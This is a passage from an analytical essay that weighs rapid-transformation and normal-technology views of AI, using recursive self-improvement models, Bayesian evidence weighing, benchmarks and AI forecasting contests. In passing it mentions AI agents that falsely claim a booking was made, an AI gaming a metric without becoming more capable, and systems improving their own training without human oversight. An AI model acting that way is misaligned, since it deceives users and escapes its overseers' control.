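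Another assumption is that research effort grows in step with efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues replace it with two quantities, the gain in capability from better algorithms and the gain in research from more capable AI. The loop sustains itself if the product of *r* and these two gains is greater than 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. On their figures, each extra point on the index has to make research at least 15 per cent more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

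To see how close AI companies are to the threshold of 15 per cent a point, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 per cent a point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, though they also think the real figure is rising. The threshold also depends on *r*. If *r* were 2, the required gain would fall by about half, and 9 per cent would be enough.

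So the calculation is useful for seeing what matters, but it is a poor basis for confidence in either thesis. In a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, two of the economists call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Forecasters who know the subject well also disagree, though by less than one might expect. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent.

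### Computing power

Research needs both thinkers and chips to run experiments on, but the simple version of the loop includes only the thinkers. Better algorithms don't produce more chips. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10 per cent.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu explain that whether the loop continues depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If a laboratory needs both in fairly fixed proportions, a million extra AI researchers will mostly sit idle waiting for chips, and the loop will stall. If better researchers can learn the same thing from fewer or smaller experiments, the loop can continue. They tried to measure how easily one can replace the other using changes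 in the relative price of researchers and computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

Small experiments may also be a poor guide to large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithmic progress has mostly helped models trained with a lot of computing power. If that is inherent to algorithms, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might invent excellent methods that they couldn't yet benefit from. But the pattern may instead have arisen because companies were buying ever more chips, which gave their researchers strong reason to look for methods that worked well at large scale. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would look for methods that suited the chips they had.

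A company can also use the money it earns from better AI to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this wider loop in their model and expect it to be slower than the one inside the laboratory. It still weakens the bottleneck over a few years, which is the timescale of the thesis. Anthropic's forecast that AI will go on to build its successors includes the condition "given enough compute".

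### Naam's objections and Patel's replies

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, uses the economists' model to argue against an explosion. In September 2026 Naam estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. The economists' own numbers imply a much smaller shortfall, since 15 per cent is less than twice 9 per cent. If the other values in their model stay the same, Naam's estimate would mean that AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, rather than the four times that Anthropic's engineers reported. The size of the shortfall therefore depends heavily on how far to trust the engineers' reports and on how much research progress a more productive engineer adds.

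Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, and he expects progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. His main objection is that ideas keep getting harder to find. Laboratories have needed exponentially more resources just to keep up the pace, and better AI may be another resource they need to do so. If so, AI could double what a laboratory's researchers get done and progress might still not accelerate, because the next improvement would also be twice as hard. Naam adds that real research is harder than the benchmarks, and that impressive figures about AI's part in it hide sharply diminishing returns. In a second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) had already argued in *Against the singularity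 hypothesis* that defenders of an intelligence explosion rely on growth assumptions they haven't adequately supported.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who had recently come to expect superintelligence by 2030, made the opposite case in November. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) starts from mathematics, where AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open problems, in 88 hours. Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open up new fields, but Patel replies that AI solved the problem anyway.

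Patel thinks this kind of ability is even more useful in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a long list of settled conjectures gives them only part of what they want. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and they don't much care why it works. He also thinks someone persistent enough could make many discoveries by combining ideas from neighbouring fields. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, believes researchers could have invented it two years earlier, because many already knew about its main ingredient.

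This is a good reply to the claim that AI can't do research without human taste. In terms of Amdahl's law, it is an argument that AI's share of the work can get close to 100 per cent. It is a weaker reply to Naam's point that ideas are getting harder to find. If AI is good at picking up discoveries that people overlooked, progress should jump and then slow down once those run out. Cunningham and colleagues list such quickly diminishing returns among the best evidence against a lasting acceleration.

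The comparison with mathematics also leaves out how much compute it can take to check a result. A computer can check a formal proof with little compute, but a company may have to train a large model to find out whether a new architecture works at that scale. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes little compute, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures.

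Patel expects automated research to produce in a single year as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, about six years' worth. Better algorithms account for only part of that progress, because the computing power used to train leading models has also grown four- to fivefold each year. If it grew at only that rate during Patel's single year, algorithms would have to make up for the five missing years of growth in computing power, so a sixfold speed-up in algorithmic progress would not be enough. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as the economists estimate, the speed-up would have to be roughly twelvefold. By Amdahl's law, that is impossible unless AI does at least 92 per cent of the research.

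### Would skill at AI research carry over to other work?

Patel agrees that today's AI is narrow. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem, he says, but it can't do his video editor's job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he argues that narrow progress in AI research still makes AI better at everything, because it produces learning methods, which tend to be general. The transformer's inventors were trying to improve machine translation, but their design also worked well for generating images. Companies first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, then found them useful in many other fields.

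One critic, Cindy Wu, objects that deciding what to measure is most of the work. An AI researcher can improve a score only after someone has turned a vague idea of general ability into a number, and the AI may find ways to raise the number without becoming more capable. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen before and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.

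Wu also pointed out that AI needs data to improve on any of these measures. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, tested how much data matters by comparing public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. Patel doesn't think this helps the sceptics, because the improvements in data came mainly from filtering text and generating artificial text. Machine learning specialists can do both without being experts in anything else, so AI systems that do research could presumably do both too.

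However, filtering can't recover information that nobody wrote down. Toner and colleagues use the term *last-mile data* for the large amount of real-world data an AI system may need to do a particular job well. AI companies have plenty of data on how to do AI research, because they do it every day, but much less on how to run a factory or manage a hospital ward. A company could therefore automate its own research completely and still have to gather data, one field at a time, before its systems were much use elsewhere.

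How much this matters depends on *sample efficiency*, or how little data a system needs to learn a new task. A person can become useful in a new job after watching colleagues for a few weeks. If AI could do the same, it would need little last-mile data. Patel's video-game test roughly measures this ability, and automated researchers could work directly on improving it. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a narrow system, while optimizing for benchmark scores, might discover a method that lets AI learn from very little data as it works. Narrow progress would then quickly become broad. I think this is the most important uncertainty in the second half of the thesis, because one such discovery would remove much of the need for last-mile data.

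Greater intelligence wouldn't remove the need for *serial experiments*. In many fields, even the best experts have to try something, see what happens, and use the result to design the next trial. Simulations already help with this in robotics, and materials science laboratories have begun to automate their experiments, but nobody yet knows how many other fields will allow either. This overlaps with the external-limits argument. A superintelligence would also have to run experiments in sequence, although it might need fewer of them.

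Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate at narrow tasks than across the board in the near term. They expect the fastest progress where a computer can check the answer, as in software and mathematics, while progress in messier areas may be slow. Toner and colleagues point out that such a lag would give governments time to respond. But if skill at AI research carries over easily to other areas, there might be very little warning. A company could keep its best systems in-house while they improved each other, and outsiders would see few effects until the company deployed them in the wider world.

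## What would count as evidence for one thesis over the other?

Both theses predict that AI will keep improving, so a better model is weak evidence for one over the other. A result favors one thesis to the extent that it was more probable under that thesis than under the other.

### Weighing an observation

The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is its probability if one thesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Suppose a reader starts with even odds, giving each thesis a 50 per cent chance. The reader then sees something that had a probability of 0.9 under the rapid-transformation thesis and 0.8 under the normal-technology thesis. The ratio is 1.125, and belief in rapid transformation should rise to

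0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

If the probabilities had been 0.6 and 0.05, the ratio would be 12, and belief would rise to 0.6 / 0.65, or about 92 per cent. Supporters of rapid transformation would have been less sure of seeing this second observation, but it is much stronger evidence for their thesis because the other side had almost no reason to expect it.

| Probability under rapid transformation | Probability under normal technology | Belief in rapid transformation if it happens | If it doesn't happen |
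|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 92% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% | 50% |

A reader who doesn't start at even odds multiplies their starting odds by the same ratio. Someone who gives rapid transformation a 10 per cent chance has odds of 1 to 9, and a ratio of 12 turns these into 12 to 9, or about 57 per cent. So two people can agree on an observation's ratio and still disagree afterwards about how likely rapid transformation is. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the debate over AGI's effects is mostly philosophical and concerns the history and future of technological change much more than the technology itself. If they are right, a lot of the dispute is about starting odds. Strong evidence could still bring the two sides together, but it would take about 21 independent observations with a ratio of 1.125 to shift the odds as much as one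 with a ratio of 12.

The hard part is finding the probabilities, because Narayanan and Kapoor published none and anyone estimating them on their behalf can easily get them wrong. For example, *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) proposes a "forecastability test", in which AI counts as continuous with the past as long as simple scaling trends keep predicting its performance. But Kokotajlo and colleagues also expect those trends to continue, and extrapolate them to superintelligence. A smooth trend is likely under both theses, so it is hardly evidence for either.

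### Ten signs of one trend

Many weak observations add up to a strong case if they are independent. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, have a combined ratio of about 3.2, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to about 76 per cent.

But suppose a new training method improves one model's reasoning, and its scores rise on ten reasoning tests. Once the first rise is known, the other nine are close to certain under either thesis, so each has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and belief stays near 53 per cent.

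Anyone who grades forecasts has to decide how to count related results. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared AI 2027's numbers for 2025 with what happened. Progress was 58 to 66 per cent of the predicted pace when they grouped the predictions into categories, but when they counted each prediction separately, the mean was 75 per cent and the median 84 per cent. They think the grouped figures are the better guide.

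Forecasts can share errors too. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when AI could replace a company's whole research staff, and all the estimates fell in 2027 or 2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods start from either Anthropic's reports about its own staff and research or METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic has been progressing. A mistake in one of these sources would shift several estimates at once.

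### Auxiliary assumptions

When a prediction fails, the thesis behind it may still be true. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because predicting anything from it requires further beliefs, called *auxiliary assumptions*, such as beliefs about the instruments. The philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that people can hold on to any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

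This is sometimes reasonable. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. In 1846 they found Neptune. They tried the same thing with Mercury, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, didn't exist, and this time the fault was in Newton's theory. Imre Lakatos, another philosopher, used cases like these to separate good repairs, which lead to new predictions, some of which come true, from bad ones, which only explain away the failure.

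The rapid-transformation thesis relies on an important auxiliary assumption to connect test results to jobs. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of programming task (timed by how long a skilled person takes) that the model can complete about half the time. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates this measure to estimate when an "automated coder" will arrive, an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. For that estimate, the team has to guess how long a time horizon an automated coder would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a huge weakness of the method and aren't sure that any finite time horizon would be enough. So if AI could do programming tasks that take a person a year, and companies still needed programmers, the team could blame the guess and keep the thesis.

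They have since added forecasts based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and on AI companies' revenue. By Lakatos's standard this is a reasonable revision, because the new forecasts can fail in ways the old one couldn't.

Their model also shows why a failed forecast can sometimes be evidence for the thesis behind it. In August 2026 even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4 per cent chance to the amount of acceleration that the team inferred from METR's figures three months later. If the inference is right, progress was faster than the model predicted, and this still favours rapid transformation as long as the acceleration was even less probable under the normal-technology thesis. It probably was, though nobody had written down a probability for it under that thesis.

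The normal-technology thesis needs auxiliary assumptions about how long each barrier will last. Narayanan expects AI agents to become reliable slowly, but he told Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that this is only the most likely outcome and that the argument doesn't logically require it. A reliable agent next year would therefore refute an assumption about speed, but not the causal chain from methods to social effects. Similarly, if AI transformed software within three years, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that software had unusually low barriers, and they might well be right. That explanation would be reasonable if they also made a further prediction, such as that medicine and law would keep changing slowly, but not if they made the same excuse for every industry in turn.

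### What would the normal-technology thesis rule out?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition. But they also say they have tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like normal technology, and it isn't easy to do both.

The causal picture at the centre of Narayanan and Kapoor's worldview rules out very little, which is why they can call it almost tautological. They also say that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, just as the disappointment over GPT-5 shouldn't have persuaded anyone of it. This is at least consistent, because a lack of progress in the laboratory can't support the thesis if progress there can't count against it.

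In July 2026, Narayanan said that the framework holds unless and until there is a discontinuity. This condition makes the thesis even harder to refute, because the framework counts as right if no discontinuity happens and stops applying if one does. Taken alone, the condition is compatible with every possible future. The thesis's testable predictions come from its accompanying claims that change will take decades and that even recursive self-improvement would not suddenly put people out of work.

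In the joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade (by roughly the end of 2035), the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. The deployment condition matters because they regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, and don't believe anyone could build it in a laboratory. If a company announced that it had strong AGI in-house, they could reply that a system nobody had tried in the world didn't yet qualify.

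A test that takes a decade is also not much help to people who have to make decisions now. Narayanan was more forthcoming about earlier signs in a conversation with Cotra, published in April 2025. According to Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, any of these would count against the idea that the outside world limits the speed of AI:

- Skills that AI learns in games carry over well to open-ended tasks, or developers build truly convincing simulations of the world.
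- Developers create a real-world ability almost entirely in the laboratory, such as driving, or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client.
- A small team builds an agent that can reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it is far too slow and expensive to sell.
- A general-purpose assistant appears in 2025 or 2026 that can send emails and book flights, and works well enough that people want to use it.
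- AI companies let their systems run teams, decide what to buy and move large sums of money.

Narayanan said the last of these would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his views. Most items on the list seem improbable if the normal-technology thesis is right, so observing any one of those could be strong evidence against it.

The assistant is the easiest to check, because its deadline is nearly up. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases through a user's accounts, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, December 2026). Meta's rival agent, Muse, had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada within a month and a half, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, October 2026). So products of the right kind exist and people want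 to try them, but whether they work well enough is still open. Sign-ups don't measure that, since many people will try a new assistant once. If Dots and Muse prove dependable, Narayanan should change his mind a good deal, on the terms he accepted in 2025.

### How long a delay would refute the rapid-transformation thesis?

One worry about the rapid-transformation thesis is that its supporters can always move the date. Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something new, but a delay in transformative AI counts against the thesis only if earlier forecasts gave that delay a low probability.

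Lifland's overall forecast in December 2025 shows how little a delay can prove. AI Futures Project reported that he gave a 10 per cent chance of an automated coder by mid-2027, 50 per cent by mid-2032 and 90 per cent by 2085. If there is no automated coder by mid-2032, Lifland will have given that outcome a 50 per cent chance, and no rival could have given it more than 100 per cent. The likelihood ratio of his view to a rival's would then be at least one half, so a reader who began at even odds should still give Lifland's view at least a 33 per cent chance. If there is still none by 2085, the reader should give it at least 9 per cent.

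A forecast this wide is sensible for someone who is unsure, and it already allows for the possibility that the rapid transformation thesis is wrong. But it defines the thesis poorly, because a change that happens "within years" has to happen before some date. The obvious choice is the end of the decade that Kokotajlo and colleagues named in the first sentence of their scenario. If 2035 passes with no superhuman AI and the economy growing at about its usual rate, their published prediction will have been wrong, whatever they are forecasting by then.

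The team's forecasts of November 2026 are much easier to test. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. If it doesn't, a reader who began at even odds between the two theses should lower their belief in rapid transformative AI to between 26 and 39 per cent, assuming that the normal-technology thesis made its absence almost certain. That is a large change for a wait of thirteen months. However, the team's forecast for automating AI research assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The team is also calling for a slowdown, and if it got one, nobody could tell from the missed date whether the team had been right.

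Anthropic has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* would count that prediction as false if no AI can do all or virtually all of AI research and development by the start of July 2027. This is a good test because employees of AI companies, at least, should find it fairly easy to tell whether it has been met. Missing the deadline would count against Anthropic's timing, but only slightly against the broader thesis of rapid transformative AI.

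A research loop that runs but achieves little would be stronger evidence against rapid transformative AI than one that starts late. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* proposes treating systems that materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight as a sign of discontinuity. This test is closer to the real disagreement than the forecastability test, but Narayanan has already allowed that a company might achieve recursive self-improvement within a year. The two sides disagree much more about what would happen next.

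The rapid-transformation side also allows for a disappointing result there. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 60 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within three years, leaving 40 per cent for a longer wait or no superintelligence at all. In some runs of the team's model, the intelligence explosion stalls until the company gets more computing power. But if a company replaced its whole research staff with AI, kept adding chips as before, and was still improving its models at the old pace several years later, that would be strong evidence against the rapid-transformation thesis, because changing the predicted starting date couldn't explain it.

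### Two days without a disagreement

In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who was trying to bring the two groups together, spent two days at a CSET workshop looking for near-term questions on which the groups strongly disagreed. They didn't find any, which surprised everyone involved. Carlini then drafted the joint statement, and both groups revised it until they were satisfied. Asterisk published it in November 2025.

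The statement does contain forecasts for the next few years, but they are shared ones:

- By 2027 or 2028, a single AI system might match or beat experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The same could be true even of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests meant to measure progress towards general intelligence.
- AI may still fail at tasks people find easy. None of the signatories would be very surprised if AI couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.
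- In early 2029 the world will probably look much as it did in 2025. People will still do most jobs, and AI won't be able to discover new science independently.

If both groups think an outcome is equally probable, its likelihood ratio is 1, and observing it favours neither thesis, however often it happens. Most news about AI in these years is very weak evidence for this reason. Both groups expected outcomes such as a slow year for AI in offices or a record score on a benchmark. Until strong AGI arrives, the signatories also expect that automating one part of AI research will shift the bottleneck to another, and that research will speed up but not dramatically.

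The wording makes some of these forecasts weaker still. "It is possible that" benchmarks will saturate would be true whether or not they did.

The statement's one good test is in a footnote. The *AI 2027* team think someone will fix the odd, spectacular failures of AI agents, such as not booking a flight and then lying that the job is done, plausibly within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will probably take much longer. Suppose the *AI 2027* team's view implies a 0.7 chance of a fix within ten years, and Narayanan and Kapoor's implies 0.2. If agents became as dependable as a human travel agent by 2035, a reader who had thought the two theses equally likely would now give rapid transformation a probability of about 78 per cent. If they hadn't, the probability would be about 27 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but few of the other shared questions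 could move a reader this far in both directions.

### The shared forecasts a year later

Recent results support the benchmark forecast. When the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all its unfamiliar, game-like environments, and the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up, so it hasn't quite met the joint statement's condition that nobody should need to tune the system for each task.

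Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, have risen similarly. The best score was 8 per cent when Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 74.2 per cent for Fable 5.2 with tools. The joint statement sets a higher bar, since it compares AI on each question with an expert in that question's field. But a year or two remains, and both groups said AI might meet that bar.

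A jump from under 1 per cent to 100 per cent in eight months should be powerful evidence for rapid transformation to someone who had expected AI to stall. It is not powerful evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, because they had publicly acknowledged the possibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats how soon powerful AI will arrive and how fast it will spread as separate disagreements, because a person can consistently expect an early arrival and a slow spread. Benchmark scores are evidence about how soon it will arrive, but they provide very little evidence about how fast it will spread.

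ARC-AGI-3 might matter more indirectly. A high score shows that a model can learn an unfamiliar game, but Narayanan told Cotra to watch for skills carrying over from games to open-ended tasks. The same model learning an unfamiliar job as easily would be that kind of evidence.

The forecast about easy tasks also looks right so far. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but their average fell to 86 per cent when a model had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question. Most of the wrong answers came from mistakes in visual perception. The researchers built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong, so its failure rate is probably higher than people would meet in everyday use. Even so, a travel agent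 who was dependable on only 86 per cent of simple requests would lose most of their customers. Both groups expected failures like these, so the results show that both understood the technology, but not which is right about its future.

### When both sides are wrong

The evidence against the forecast about science is much stronger. On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle, in every dimension. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), along with a version that a computer can check. The same month, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and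 Truly Subcubic APSP*, which overturned two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. The Millennium Prize problem that Patel mentions is more famous than either of these problems.

For mathematics, the joint forecast has already proved wrong, more than two years before its deadline. A strict reader could disagree, because the statement doesn't define "independently" or "science". People had posed all of these problems and judged them worth solving long before, and mathematics needs no laboratory. On that reading, AI has yet to choose its own question about the physical world and answer it. But few people in 2025 would have read the forecast so narrowly. If a graduate student had proved the local smoothing conjecture, nobody would have denied that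 the student had made a discovery just because someone else had posed the problem.

When two groups make the same wrong forecast, the error can still favour the group that was less confident in it. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with this part of the statement because they didn't expect strong AGI any time soon. The *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely", since they thought strong AGI in 2027 was plausible. Suppose the normal-technology thesis gave a 5 per cent chance to independent discovery by early 2029, and the rapid-transformation thesis gave it 40 per cent. The discovery would then have a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of rapid transformation, raising belief in that thesis from 50 to 89 per cent. Without the discovery, belief would fall only to 39 per cent.

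That calculation favours rapid transformation too much, because AI made a discovery without strong AGI, which neither group expected. If AI can make mathematical discoveries while it is still unreliable at ordinary work, such a discovery is much weaker evidence of strong AGI than either group supposed, and the probability of seeing one under the normal-technology thesis should have been well above 5 per cent. At 20 per cent, the ratio would be 2, which would move even odds to a 67 per cent probability of rapid transformation.

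Narayanan can make part of this reply without hindsight, because his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, had already argued that AI is much better at tasks where the answer can be verified. A proof that a computer can check is the clearest case. But he had also said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great moments of invention in which someone connects two unrelated fields. He presented his explanations for this as hypotheses and asked for experiments. The October proofs make his claim about invention harder to defend, but how much harder depends on whether the models found new connections or searched persistently among known methods.

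## Has AI outperformed people where the normal-technology thesis said it would not?

Although the two groups found no near-term disagreement at their workshop, Narayanan and Kapoor had already published two predictions that the *AI 2027* team disputes:

- *Forecasting.* AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. They mean this particularly of teams, and especially of people with simple automated tools.
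- *Persuasion.* AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

Neither prediction has a deadline, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't quantify "meaningfully". An AI that only equals the best people would refute neither prediction. Nor would an AI that forecasts just as well at a thousandth of the price, although it might matter a great deal in practice.

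### Irreducible error

The forecasting prediction rests on Narayanan and Kapoor's view that trained people already forecast nearly as accurately as the randomness of events allows. They call the error that nobody can avoid the *irreducible error*.

The *Brier score*, a common measure of accuracy, makes the idea easier to see. It is the square of the gap between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose the evidence available today gives a government a probability *p* of winning an election, and a forecaster says *q*. The forecaster's expected score is

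*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

No forecaster can reduce the first term. If *p* is 0.7, a perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and still expects a score of 0.21. Someone who says 80 per cent expects 0.22, so no AI can improve on that person's expected score by more than 0.01.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the limit on forecasting accuracy depends on the available data, so better polling leads to better forecasts. They also think that raw computing power helps much less in forecasting than in chess, because a well-trained team with fairly simple tools can extract almost all the useful information from the evidence.

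### Is there anything special about the human level?

In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason why people should be near the limit. He argues that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where evolution did not select for highly accurate probability forecasts, so it would be a strange coincidence if people had become as good at forecasting as possible.

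Alexander also argues that the apparent human limit in forecasting has risen before. Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who began studying forecasting in the 1980s, identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did better than earlier experts. Around 2015, Metaculus developed ways of weighting many people's forecasts that beat any individual. Someone looking for the human limit would have pointed to professional pundits in 1980 and to the best individual superforecasters in 2010. Alexander concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, and that there may not be much room left for improvement.

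Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the evolutionary argument misses their point, because they don't think biology sets the limit on human ability. Better data, tools and training improve human forecasts, and if AI research finds a better way to forecast, people can learn it too.

This reply answers the savanna argument and also makes Alexander's history evidence for their side, since every advance he lists came from better methods rather than better brains. But that history also shows people repeatedly finding room for improvement when they seemed to have reached the limit, which counts against the claim that hardly any room remains. The reply also makes the prediction harder to test, because a human team that may use the best AI forecaster can copy its answer and so can hardly lose. Narayanan and Kapoor's original wording was stricter. It referred to "simple automated tools", which does not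 describe a system that sends out several AI agents to read two hundred sources.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus has run the most careful head-to-head comparison, over six seasons since 2024. For the spring 2026 contest, it recruited ten professional forecasters with excellent records on its site and gave them 99 questions. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had to answer during the last hour and a half, without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so a bot couldn't qualify through luck on the shared ones. It then combined each side's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

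The score for a yes-or-no question that turns out "yes" is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

so a negative number means that the professionals did better. The last column below converts each season's average into a more familiar form. It gives the probability the bots would have put on an event that happened, if the professionals had said 70 per cent.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
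|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer figure, which covers questions from May to August. A gap of 0.26 points is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). For most practical purposes, the bots caught up with the professionals in the year before spring 2026, after four seasons with no clear sign of gaining on them.

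The professionals still do better as individuals. Wilson found that in the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots didn't help either; a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

These results cover much more than geopolitics. The spring questions included Tesla's deliveries and the price of petrol as well as elections and wars. The bots were ahead on questions with a numerical answer (+3.47) and behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice ones (−5.02). Metaculus warns against reading much into these figures because the samples are small. Still, questions about elections and wars usually take the forms on which the bots were behind, so the overall tie may overstate their performance on the subject that Narayanan and Kapoor chose.

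### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest open to people and machines, with about fifty questions each season. Many are political, such as who will win Nepal's elections or whether the United States will attack Iran. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the summer Cup, the first time an AI had won, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

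Metaculus forecasters had not expected this so soon. When Alexander wrote *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* for Astral Codex Ten in July, they gave a bot a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer Cup, but a 95 per cent chance of winning a Cup before 2030.

The win is a milestone, but it doesn't refute the prediction. Luck matters a lot over fifty questions, and the more strong bots enter, the likelier it is that at least one has a lucky season. The entrants also compete as individuals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor were most interested in teams. De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). But he now thinks the best language models are close to the best people on social and political questions, a year after writing that they couldn't compete. He works with Preseen, so he isn't a neutral observer.

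He used to think that forecasting depended on judgement, which people get from living in the world and AI lacks. He now suspects that people often use judgement because proper analysis would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board, and for another it checked Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. If most of the gain comes from reading and calculating more than people have time for, then speed matters in forecasting, and forecasting is more like chess than Narayanan and Kapoor supposed.

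Speed matters for making money. The founder of one AI forecasting company told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Its advantage may have been speed rather than better judgement, because a bot can search hundreds of markets for mispriced bets every week, which a person can't do. The founder didn't expect to get the same return again, since the system had already taken most of the easy profits.

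### Parity with a human score from 2024

ForecastBench, a third source of evidence, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above the median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites.

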